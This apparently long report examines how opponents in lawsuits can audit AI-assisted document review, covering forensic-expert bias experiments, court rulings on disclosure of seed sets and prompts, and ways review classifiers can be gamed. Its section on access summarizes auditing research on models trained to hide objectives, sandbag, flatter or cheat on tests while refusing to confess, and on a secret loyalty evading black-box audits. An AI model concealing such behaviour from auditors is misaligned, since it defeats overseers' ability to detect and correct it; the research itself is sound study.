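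Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations by deceiving their participants. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), the deception included hints of future work if the consultation went well. Only four participants realised they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their data.

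The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist for psychopathy that calls for judgments such as whether someone is "glib" or "superficially charming". The Static-99R requires less judgment. The experts gave scores that favored the side they thought had hired them, and this effect was larger on the PCL-R. On the Static-99R, the difference between the two sides' experts was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

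Experts in real trials differ in the same direction. A Palo Alto University guide for forensic psychologists describes an earlier study of trials of sexually violent offenders in which opposing experts had scored the same people on the PCL-R. Their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the differences consistently favoured the side that had hired the expert. Part of that could be because lawyers choose which experts to hire. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* points out that a score of 30 or more usually counts as the danger zone, so a six-point difference can matter a great deal.

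The experts in the experiment did not recognize the bias in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them the scores so they could compare their own with others'. When asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, publicly employed experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts.

Deciding whether an email bears on how a company promotes people is a subjective judgment, much like deciding whether somebody is glib. If lawyers behave as the psychologists did, the company's lawyers will label too few borderline emails responsive and the employee's lawyers will label too many, without either side lying. An opposing audit would then show how much the labels depend on who applied them, but the correct number of responsive emails would not necessarily be halfway between the two sides' counts.

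The experiment doesn't show whether loyalty or the hope of more work biased the experts. If it was loyalty, a flat fee from a central fund would not remove the bias as long as the expert knew whose case she was helping. A court could have the borderline emails labeled by someone who doesn't know which side is paying. The opposing auditor could then concentrate on questions with definite answers, such as whether the company left a manager's mailbox out of the search.

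### When two experts help the person deciding

A judge might still learn something from two biased experts if each exposes the other's errors. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this with 324 students and a set of math problems that each had two possible answers. The students had 60 seconds per problem, and they gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

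Some students worked alone. Others first heard from two fellow students acting as experts, who had both seen the correct answer and could lie about it. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. Everyone knew the experts were opponents, but the students didn't know which one was paid for correct answers.

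Opposition alone raised the students' estimated chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. The statistical evidence for this gain was mixed, and the students did not earn significantly more. Opposition helped most when both experts happened to tell the truth. Students seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were being honest, and this assumption was nearly always correct, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

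Fines for lying had a much larger effect. A $15 fine raised the chance of a correct answer by 56 percentage points, and a $1 fine raised it by 51, even though the hostile expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading everybody. Letting the experts argue for their answers raised it by about 44 points. The hostile expert still lied every time, but many students could tell whose reasons were better.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then used the experiments to see who benefited and on which problems. They divided the students by their scores on a standard mathematics test, and counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. In some conditions, the experimenter corrected false statements before the students heard them, either always or half the time. The table gives estimated earnings per problem in cents. A student could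 earn at most 50 cents per problem, although some of the statistical model's estimates are slightly higher.

| What the students heard | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, with an exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| The same, with false statements corrected half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
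| The same, with false statements always corrected | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| The same, with a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| The same, with a $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

Opposition by itself did not help the weaker students. Hearing the experts' reasons helped them a lot, except on hard problems, where students earned about as much as when the experts gave no reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments on these problems were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. For most judges, a dispute about whether a sample of training labels is biased will be a hard problem. In some of the debate experiments with AI models, weak judges similarly gained little from a critic whose claims they could not check.

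Correcting the experts half the time, with no fine, left students worse off on hard problems than if they had worked alone. Perhaps the students trusted statements that nobody had corrected. Adding a $1 fine to these checks raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, but a $2 fine raised them only to 14 cents, so the individual figures are not very reliable. Still, a court that spot-checks an auditor's claims should probably also punish the auditor for false ones.

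Fines work in these experiments because the experts know the right answer and the experimenter can prove that they lied. Fines would do little to change the forensic psychologists' scores, because the psychologists believed them. The comparison group had no expert, so the experiments don't show whether two opposing experts are better than one neutral expert.

Research with mock jurors is less encouraging about opposing experts. *Expert Evidence*, a summary on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, reports that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flaws in an expert's methods. Opposing experts find the flaws, but hearing one seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general instead of helping them tell good research from bad. If judges react the same way, an opposing audit could discredit a carefully trained classifier almost as easily as a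 carelessly trained one.

Both experts in the mathematics experiments knew the answer, but in a real dispute the decisive facts may never come out. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied this situation in the laboratory to test Shin's prediction that adversarial and inquisitorial procedures would handle it differently. Giving the auditor more access to the system should make the decisive facts more likely to come out.

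### What more access adds

AI researchers can test the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much access to the training data, or to anything else, contributed, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

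*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. It used ten models and a single team of auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Some methods that use a model's internals seemed promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Similarly, an opposing expert who already believes that a classifier is biased could find signs of bias in its internals that she would not have picked out in a blind test.

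To make their results repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They used two methods to teach the behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

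| What the agent could do besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Choose the opening words of the model's replies, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
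| Have the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |

None of the three best tools needed access to the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that needed this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by nearly four points. On the most difficult group of models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

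Extra access sometimes made things worse because the agent spent its time on false leads. When it altered a model to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent also neglected a good tool and missed good clues. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue plain text without the second model's help, it never tried. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The model's internals pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the cheating.

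An opponent in a lawsuit could have the same trouble. Without an expert who can use training logs and model weights, the employee may learn less from them than from a well-chosen sample of emails.

The agent never saw the training data, but some of the best tools seem to have worked by making the models reproduce traces of it. Some models had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When these models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the model had learned it.

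Having the model continue plain text was similarly successful with models that had learned their behaviour from written documents, and auditors found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations. The technique added much less for models that had learned from sample conversations. Each of those models had trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, so an auditor who could read them would hardly need special tools. The full training data of a large language model is far too big to read, and a fault in it may be much less obvious. But a document-review classifier learns from a few thousand labels, and an opponent who has to choose should probably ask for those labels before the model's internals.

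The success rates don't account for false accusations. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent faced no penalty even if nine out of ten accusations were wrong. A litigant who made ten accusations to find one real fault would cause the company considerable expense and might lose the judge's confidence. The agent also had no client, so the experiment can't show whether an auditor with a stake in the outcome would search harder or just accuse more freely. The researchers also planted the behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident.

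It can also help to know what to suspect, as the former employee might. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), none of five simple black-box techniques detected a model's secret loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured. Detection rose only modestly once they knew.

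## Court disputes over how document-review AI was trained

In American lawsuits, the two sides usually negotiate what an auditor may see, and a judge steps in only when they can't agree. Since about 2012, requesting parties have asked for the labels used to train technology-assisted review (TAR) classifiers, and judges still disagree about whether to order their disclosure. In 2026 judges began to hear similar demands about language models, which take written instructions instead of a seed set of labeled documents.

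Judges generally presume that the producing party may choose its own method. The reason, according to the Sedona Principles, a set of guidelines on electronic discovery, is that the party holding the documents is best placed to decide how to search them. But in the case behind the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *PTO 9 Order on ESI Protocol Disputes* (2024), Uber wanted to write this principle into the ground rules and the plaintiffs objected.

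### Who let the other side see the seed set

Three years after he approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck reviewed the early cases when he approved a search protocol in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*. In *Da Silva Moore Revisited*, Peck (2015) found that courts had split over the seed set where the parties had not agreed to share it.

| Case | What the requesting party could see | How that came about |
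|---|---|---|
| *Da Silva Moore* (2012) | Every seed document, relevant or not, unless privileged | The defendant volunteered it |
| *Actos* (2012) | The seed set, which experts from both sides labelled together | The parties agreed |
| *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. HSBC* (2012) | Responsive and non-responsive seed documents, unless privileged | The judge required it |
| *Biomet* (2013) | No right to see seed documents | The judge found no authority to compel disclosure |
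| *Bridgestone v. IBM* (2014) | Responsive and non-responsive seed documents | The producing party offered them, and the judge expected full openness |
| *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) | Every document in the control sets, unless privileged | The parties agreed |

Most of this openness was voluntary. The argument for Biomet is that discovery entitles an opponent to relevant documents, and much of a seed set is irrelevant by definition. The judge accepted that he couldn't order Biomet to disclose its seed set but suggested that it rethink its refusal. A company that expects to need the judge's goodwill later might take that suggestion seriously.

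The control sets in *Rio Tinto* may have been more useful to an opponent than a seed set. A control set is a random sample of documents that lawyers label at the start and use to measure the classifier, but not to train it. An opponent who reads it can check both the measurements and what the lawyers counted as responsive.

### Judging the search by its results

Producing parties would rather have courts look at what a search found than at how they trained the software. The US Tax Court took this view in *Dynamo Holdings* in 2014. The Internal Revenue Service feared that a company using technology-assisted review (TAR) would give it an incomplete set of documents. The court said it would not tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should review paper files, so it saw no reason to choose between people and software. If the agency later had support for believing that documents were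 missing, it could return to court.

Peck suggested that an opponent could find such support by asking for a statistical estimate of recall at the end, looking for gaps in what she received, and having someone check samples of the rejected documents. He also cited an article by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, two specialists in TAR, who thought that disclosing the seed set offered "false comfort". Sound labels on a few thousand documents don't show how the classifier handled the other million, and the first labels matter less with continuous learning. Unsound labels are still a good reason to distrust the result.

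Peck also worried that if courts examined TAR more strictly than keyword searches or manual review, companies might spend more arguing about it than they saved by using it, and would go back to the older methods. Lawyers call this the "TAR tax". Emory and Grossman believe that long fights over seed sets, training examples and discarded documents held back adoption of TAR, and they want courts to avoid repeating this with generative AI. They draw on long experience, but nobody seems to have measured how many companies avoided TAR for this reason.

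### Teva's refusal to show 5,000 documents

*In re Valsartan* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, is one clear example of the TAR tax. Patients filed about 670 separate personal injury complaints claiming that a contaminated blood-pressure drug had harmed them, and the drug makers faced a possible bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. The two sides spent months negotiating search terms. Then, two weeks before its first documents were due, the manufacturer Teva announced that it would also use a continuous-learning classifier and might not read the documents the classifier ranked low.

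The patients' lawyers objected to this "layering" of one filter on another. If search terms catch 80% of the responsive documents and a classifier catches 80% of those, the opponent gets only 64%. A sample of what the classifier rejected would not include the documents that the search terms had missed. The lawyers said they would never have agreed to the search terms if they had known about the second filter.

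The two sides nearly reached an agreement with the court's help in August 2020. It failed because Teva refused to put the agreement on the record or let the patients' lawyers read 5,000 documents that the classifier had rejected. Teva said it would review everything by hand instead, although it called this extremely burdensome.

Teva then tested the classifier without telling the other side. Its lawyers spent 330.6 hours reading a random sample of 15,000 rejected documents and judged 109 to be responsive, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Teva said almost all of the 109 were duplicates or only marginally relevant. In October it asked the court either to let it skip reviewing the remaining documents or to make the patients pay for the review.

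Teva had a decent argument for stopping its review. It had 260,375 documents left to review from its most important custodians, the employees whose files it was searching. If the sample was representative, about 1,900 of these were responsive, and finding them by hand would have taken about 5,700 hours, or three hours each. However, those 1,900 would be about 5% of all the responsive documents if Teva had already found 36,000 others, but 50% if it had found only 1,900. Teva's lawyers had also decided which documents counted as responsive. The patients' lawyers argued that they couldn't respond on equal terms to a test Teva had excluded them from.

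The court agreed that a producing party may normally choose its own method, but held that Teva had given up some of that freedom by signing a protocol that required it to discuss technology-assisted review (TAR) before using it. The court refused Teva's requests, and also refused to make Teva continue manual review or produce everything unread. Teva had to use the TAR protocol the parties had negotiated in August. The court did not decide whether the classifier worked.

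### What 300 rejected documents can reveal

In *Winfield*, the judge inspected New York City's training process in private and then also ordered the City to give the plaintiffs a sample of 300 non-privileged documents. Private inspection protects the lawyers' thinking, but it relies on a judge who knows the documents less well than either side does. The sample lets the plaintiffs use what they know about the case, and a lawyer can read 300 documents in a few days.

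A judge in California used the same remedy in July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection and competition agency, was suing Uber and suspected that the company's classifier was learning from bad labels. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% finished. The FTC calculated a total of about 72,000, which it called shockingly low. Uber replied that the 25% figure excluded messages on the workplace chat service Slack and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

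Uber and the FTC also disagreed about why Uber was marking only 10% of documents responsive. Uber thought its broad search terms brought in many irrelevant documents, while the FTC thought Uber's reviewers were reading the requests too narrowly. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that "[t]here is no real way to answer that question without data" and ordered Uber to hand over 300 random, non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first seed set. If the labels were bad, he could order Uber to retrain the model. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was only 11 days away.

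Uber had argued that the labels were work product. Hixson pointed out that if rejecting a document reveals a lawyer's thinking, so does accepting one, and by that logic no party would ever have to produce any documents.

A sample this small can be informative. Suppose the seed set had 10,000 documents and Uber's reviewers marked 1,000 responsive and 9,000 not. If they wrongly rejected 270 of the 9,000, or 3%, they missed about a fifth of the truly responsive documents, and the FTC could expect to find nine of these mistakes in its sample. If it found none, the error rate would very probably be below 1%, which would mean the reviewers missed no more than about 8% of the responsive documents. But the sample tests only the first labels, not how the classifier handled the rest of the collection, and the FTC has to trust Uber to draw it fairly.

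### Error rates the plaintiffs could not get

Two days before the Uber order, another magistrate judge in the same court refused a request that was arguably less intrusive. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, paying LinkedIn subscribers accused the company of monopolizing its market. LinkedIn filtered its documents with 25 sets of search terms and gave the remaining documents to Relativity aiR, a tool that uses a language model. The tool made the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and people checked samples of its decisions. The subscribers wanted to know the estimated elusion rate, the error rate and how many people were checking the tool's decisions. They also wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all its files without filtering them first.

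Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that she treated the request for figures as discovery on discovery. Courts disfavour such requests because they rarely concern the merits of the case and rarely justify their cost. The requesting party must therefore show a specific deficiency in what it received. The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents, and Beeler did not consider that enough.

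The request to drop the search terms failed for similar reasons. The files of just two of the 19 custodians came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the tool on everything would have been expensive. The subscribers had not objected to any of the search terms when LinkedIn disclosed them in May. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the terms within 21 days and allowed the subscribers to return to court if the sides couldn't agree on specific changes.

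Toal and colleagues, who work for the law firm Paul, Weiss, approve of the ruling. They think a company with a reasonable process should not have to open it for inspection just because an opponent is uneasy, and that the rule should be the same whether the company uses keywords, a classifier or a language model. Their view has some merit, since an opponent can dispute how the company calculated any error rate, and the parties to a lawsuit about subscription prices could end up arguing about statistics instead.

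The subscribers needed evidence of a deficiency to get the figures that might have shown one. LinkedIn's reviewers were already checking samples of the documents the software rejected, so the company could probably have reported an elusion rate at little extra cost. The argument about expense is therefore much weaker for the figures than for the search terms.

The ruling also conflicts with Shin's model of arbitration, in which the party with better information should bear the burden of proof. But the earlier example assumed that only half of all searches were adequate. If nearly all are, a judge who puts the burden on the company will err mostly by condemning good searches. With the same figures for what each side can prove, the burden belongs on the opponent once more than seven in eight searches are adequate. Judges who require opponents to identify a specific deficiency may believe, perhaps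 correctly, that most companies search properly, but the rulings don't include figures that would show whether they do.

The LinkedIn order conflicts only partly with the Uber order. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, point out that Beeler relied on the parties' agreement about electronic documents, which required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR. Even so, the FTC had inferred a fault from low numbers, and the LinkedIn subscribers had similarly inferred one from a document count. The FTC was allowed to read documents, while the subscribers couldn't get a percentage. Neither order binds other judges, a point that ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* makes about *Schulte*.

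### What the Cerebras parties gave away

A week after *Schulte*, the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to exchange almost everything that Beeler had refused to order, along with every prompt. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that they also agreed on rules for layering, or using two filters. A party that wants to do this must disclose and discuss it, compare the number of documents found with and without the extra filter, and let the other side sample the documents that filter excluded.

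Twigger, a lawyer who hosts Minerva26's podcast on discovery rulings, said she would never have agreed to such terms and wasn't sure why the parties did. She concludes from the two cases that parties who want access should negotiate for it at the start, because a judge is unlikely to grant it later.

This advice is most useful to litigants who can offer disclosure in return. Two companies that each hold millions of documents can offer each other the same access. The former employee suing over promotions has perhaps a few hundred emails, too few to need AI review. She has no prompts to disclose in exchange, so she depends more on what a judge will order.

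### An expert witness's prompts

The clearest order to disclose prompts so far came in a case where a defendant wanted to audit the plaintiff's use of AI. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. The foundation's expert, Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". She and her research assistant had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants had produced.

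In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the Foundation to disclose the AI prompts its expert witness had used to narrow down the documents. According to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026), he reasoned that an opponent may examine an expert's methods, and that this narrowing was one of hers. Shell could then ask whether the prompts had selected documents that supported her conclusions and excluded the rest.

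The Foundation objected that Shell had never made a formal request, that the rules on expert evidence required much less disclosure, and that the parties had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications. Farrish had not found the agreement clear enough to cover prompts. Shell answered that AI deserved no "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay Handing Over AI Prompts, Shell Contends* (2026). Mayer Brown thought the order had little precedent and warned that opponents might start asking for every draft prompt and chat log, including ones nobody had kept.

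The district court suspended the order while it considered the objections. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all of them in November 2026. He also reasoned that an expert's report must state the basis for her opinions, which includes the prompts that determined which documents she read. The Foundation has until December 18 to comply.

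Shell may still not learn much, because the Foundation told it in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and no complete record exists. According to eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026), Farrish's order requires the Foundation to say so in a signed response if a diligent search turns up nothing more. The court can punish the Foundation if that response proves untrue. This discourages lying but can't recover lost prompts, so a court that wants prompts to be available for an audit has to tell the parties to save them before anyone starts writing them.

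### Whether lawyers' prompts deserve protection

The ruling about Oreskes doesn't settle whether a producing party must disclose the prompts its lawyers write to find responsive documents. The other side needs to test how an expert reached the opinion she offers as evidence, but a lawyer running a document search isn't a witness. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) concludes that whether prompts are protected depends less on the technology than on who wrote them, why, and under what terms of service. In August 2026, Berman and colleagues still considered the disclosure question open.

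Emory and Grossman argue that courts should normally protect these prompts unless the parties agree to share them or the production proves deficient. Their argument, as ComplexDiscovery summarizes it, depends on which older kind of material a prompt most resembles. Courts routinely make parties exchange search terms, because a list of words reveals little about a lawyer's thinking. But in *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), an appeals court protected a lawyer's choice of documents for preparing a witness, because it would have revealed his view of the case. A refined prompt could reveal more than a document selection or a seed set, since it contains the lawyer's reasons in plain English.

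Mack and Robinson (2026), in *EDRM Project and Advisory Council Leaders Author Groundbreaking Paper*, describe three levels of protection for prompts. Final prompts would get strong protection, and drafts would get even more because they show how the lawyer's thinking changed. A prompt that only repeats the opponent's request would get little or none. US law also distinguishes facts a lawyer has gathered from the lawyer's opinions. An opponent can sometimes obtain the facts by showing substantial need, but the opinions are much harder to obtain.

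Emory and Grossman propose that, instead of disclosure, the producing party test its results by sampling, report recall and precision, and keep its final prompts. If the results were poor or suggested deliberate bias, a judge or special master could read the prompts in private. Grossman was Teva's paid consultant in the Valsartan case and, as a special master, helped negotiate a similar protocol for lawsuits over hair relaxers.

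The court decisions cited for keeping document-review prompts secret offer less support than they first appear to. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a judge protected prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT. The lawyers were using those prompts to investigate their opponent's product, not to decide which of their own clients' documents the opponent would receive, which is where the temptation to cheat arises.

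Hixson's answer to Uber doesn't apply to prompts. He reasoned that rejected documents reveal no more than accepted ones, which the producing party has to hand over anyway. A prompt reveals more because it can contain what a witness told the lawyers or what the lawyers expect to have to defend. An opponent can check the labels on a sample of documents without learning any of this.

The prompt should be disclosed, on this argument, because it may be the only place where a deliberate omission is easy to see. If the employer's lawyers wrote that complaints about promotion are responsive only if they mention race or sex, an opponent who read the prompt would object at once, since many employees complain of unfair treatment without saying why they think it happened. Sampling the rejected documents could also expose the omission, but not if the same lawyers label the sample by the same rule. Emory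 and Grossman's proposal therefore works much better if the opponent, or someone else outside the producing party, labels at least part of the sample.

The argument for protecting prompts also depends on courts ordering the tests. The subscribers in *Schulte* asked for an elusion rate and an error rate, the kind of evidence Emory and Grossman recommend as a substitute for prompts, but the court refused. If a court protects the prompts because testing is available and then refuses to order disclosure of the test results, the opposing party has almost no way to show that the production is deficient, so the exception for deficient productions will rarely help.

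Their warning that disclosure would lead to vague prompts deserves some weight, and they tested the prompts in their worked example on a real review system. But a lawyer who must meet a recall target, and knows that someone else will check, can't write prompts so vague that the review misses responsive documents. She could still write broad prompts and accept more irrelevant documents, which would mostly cost her own client money. The harm they predict is therefore greatest where nobody checks recall.

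A court could reasonably start by letting the opposing party read a sample of the rejected documents, and turn to the prompts only if the sample suggests that the review missed too many relevant ones. Expert witnesses' prompts are different because an expert's method is part of the evidence.

### Litigants without technical help

Access does little for a party that can't understand what it receives. The law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach have raised this problem of unequal technical capacity in litigation. The auditors who won something in these disputes were mostly well equipped. The FTC is a federal agency, Shell is one of the world's largest oil companies, and the patients suing Teva had experienced lawyers and their own consultants on electronic documents.

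A rule that requires objectors to identify a specific deficiency is hardest on people without such help. To object that 25 sets of search terms are too narrow, a litigant needs either inside knowledge of how the company's employees write or an expert who can test the terms. The former employee may know how her colleagues wrote, but she probably can't afford an expert. Prompts are easier to read than a classifier's settings, but predicting how a model will apply them still takes some skill. Checking a random sample of rejected emails takes the least skill, because she and her lawyer can read the emails and say which ones matter.

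### Disputes that never reach a judge

Published rulings come from a small and unusual set of cases. Parties who trust each other seldom ask a judge to rule, and a party who never suspects that documents are missing has no reason to complain. Peck wrote an opinion in *Rio Tinto*, instead of just signing the parties' agreement, because lawyers were so interested in TAR at the time. The number of rulings for and against disclosure is therefore weak evidence of how often opponents get access.

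Prosecutors rarely appear in these rulings, but Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) report in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* that prosecutors investigating a company often demand details of its TAR protocol. Prosecutors sometimes also insist that the company run generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms, which Beeler refused to make LinkedIn do. Companies have fewer procedural protections in an investigation than in a lawsuit, and a company that hopes to avoid charges has good reason to agree. Robey-Phillips and Solinger, who advise such companies, recommend settling the protocol beforehand and keeping records of it.

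The record also lacks true recall, the share of all relevant documents that a review actually found. Uber's 75% was a target, and Teva's 0.73% came from its own lawyers' labels. In Gujarat, engineers repeated the auditors' pollution readings, but no one did a similar check here by relabelling the documents that Biomet's classifier rejected and comparing the results with those from a case in which the opponent saw the seed set. The rulings therefore show which arguments persuaded judges, but not whether opponents who got access received more of the documents they were owed.

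## How document-review AI can be gamed, and what blind testing catches

An opponent who wins the right to read a sample of rejected documents still has to work out what she can learn from it. Guha and colleagues studied document review the way security researchers study a computer system, by asking how someone might deliberately make it fail. They found six weaknesses. Honest lawyers can run into almost all of them by accident, and an outsider can rarely tell whether the failure was deliberate.

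| Weakness | What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training examples | The classifier does badly on kinds of document it hardly saw in training | Lawyers picked the examples by hand | Random examples from every group of documents, open to inspection by the opponent or a neutral expert |
| Documents the software misreads | Bad scans, misspellings or masses of near-copies mislead the classifier | Garbled text, or many drafts of one email | Remove duplicates, use modern text recognition and disclose how the software prepares the text |
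| One model for several requests | A request with many responsive documents drowns out one with few | Nearly everything produced answers the same request | Separate models, or a separate recall figure for each request |
| Stopping too early | Whole groups of documents stay unread | The last batches still contain important documents | A stopping rule agreed beforehand, and a random sample of the unread documents |
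| Averages that hide gaps | A good overall figure conceals a bad result for one type of document | The company reports a single figure | Recall for each type of document, and a look at individual errors |
| Private test data | Companies that are often in court learn where each program fails, and their opponents don't | The company changes its settings from case to case without a good reason | Public test collections, and an explanation of the settings |

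Unrepresentative training examples are a known problem in other uses of machine learning. Commercial speech-recognition programs made more mistakes with Black speakers of African-American Vernacular English than with speakers of Californian dialects, probably because they were trained mostly on white Californians. A classifier trained on few emails from a mailing list may similarly make more mistakes on the rest of that list.

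Combining requests can have the same effect. Guha and colleagues imagine one request that covers 100,000 documents about patents and another that covers 21 emails about an industry group. The emails make up 0.02% of the responsive documents, so a classifier could miss them all with almost no change in its score. In earlier simulations by Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, continuous learning reached high recall on every part of a request with many parts, but Guha and colleagues want tests on more kinds of data before they dismiss the problem.

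The 21 emails come from a real dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom, in which nobody used technology-assisted review (TAR). Qualcomm denied taking part in a body that set video standards. At trial, Broadcom showed that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails from that body's mailing list, and new searches found thousands of other relevant documents.

Guha and colleagues tested the effect of stopping labelling early by hiding two relevant documents among 1,329 irrelevant emails. They gave a simple classifier one of the two as a training example and had it select documents one at a time for labelling. Until about the 400th label, it classified the other relevant document as irrelevant with high confidence. Anyone who stopped at 300 labels would have had no sign that a relevant document was missing. This was a single small test, and better software might have done better.

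### Possible but preventable

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. The worst kinds require someone to deliberately alter documents or mislead the court, which courts already punish. Attempts to hide documents tend to succeed only partly, because the missing facts can surface in other searches or when witnesses testify, as they did in the Qualcomm case. A carefully negotiated protocol can block the easiest tricks.

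The threat of punishment is the least convincing part of this argument. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that courts rarely sanction lawyers for discovery failures, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied. They expect most gaming to take forms that often break no rule, such as stopping early, combining requests and reporting a single average. They found no data on how often gaming happens.

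Guha and colleagues would rather improve the measurements than make companies share their training sets, partly to avoid the "TAR tax". But measurements are a good substitute for access only if companies can't easily game them, so the protocol matters a great deal.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a company holds 800 responsive reports and 200 responsive emails. Its classifier finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. The company can truthfully report 75% recall, which is within the range that parties commonly accept. But the classifier found 87.5% of the reports and only 25% of the emails, and in a case like the former employee's, the evidence is probably in the emails.

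The plaintiffs in *Epic v. Apple* made a similar complaint, saying that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple produced were versions of one automatically generated email. They argued that Apple could report more than 75% recall even if it had found only 57% of the other responsive documents.

The arithmetic supports them. If Apple found all 2.2 million automated emails, and the 1.6 million other documents it found were 57% of those it should have found, it missed about 1.2 million. Its overall recall would still be 76% (3.8 million out of 5 million). The parties had already sensibly agreed to leave any large set of duplicates or automated documents out of the calculation, but the dispute arose anyway.

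A company can also send its opponent a huge number of irrelevant documents while reporting good results. In a lawsuit over airline prices, a test on a control set gave an estimated recall of 85% and precision of 58%. The plaintiffs then received 3.5 million documents, of which only 16.7% were responsive. That is fewer than 600,000 responsive documents, compared with the roughly 2 million expected at 58% precision.

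Separate figures for each type of document would expose many of these gaps, but they need much bigger samples. To measure a recall of 25% to within ten percentage points, a lawyer needs about 72 responsive emails in her sample. If one document in 100 is a responsive email, she would have to label about 7,200 random documents to find 72. Guha and colleagues accept that this may be impractical when responsive documents are rare. An opponent who already suspects a category can test it with much less work, as in the adaptive audits described earlier.

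### Labelling a mixed sample blind

A lawyer who knows the software rejected a document may be inclined to agree, especially if disagreeing means more work for her client. Magistrate Judge Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) deals with this by hiding from the reviewer which documents the software rejected. The order comes from *Broiler Chicken*, an antitrust case about chicken prices, and other litigants have since borrowed from it.

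Once a company thinks it has finished its review, it divides the documents into three piles: those it identified as responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those nobody read because the software ruled them out. It draws 500 documents at random from each of the first two piles and 2,000 from the third. It then mixes the 3,000 documents, and a lawyer who knows the case labels each one without being told which pile it came from or how it was labeled before.

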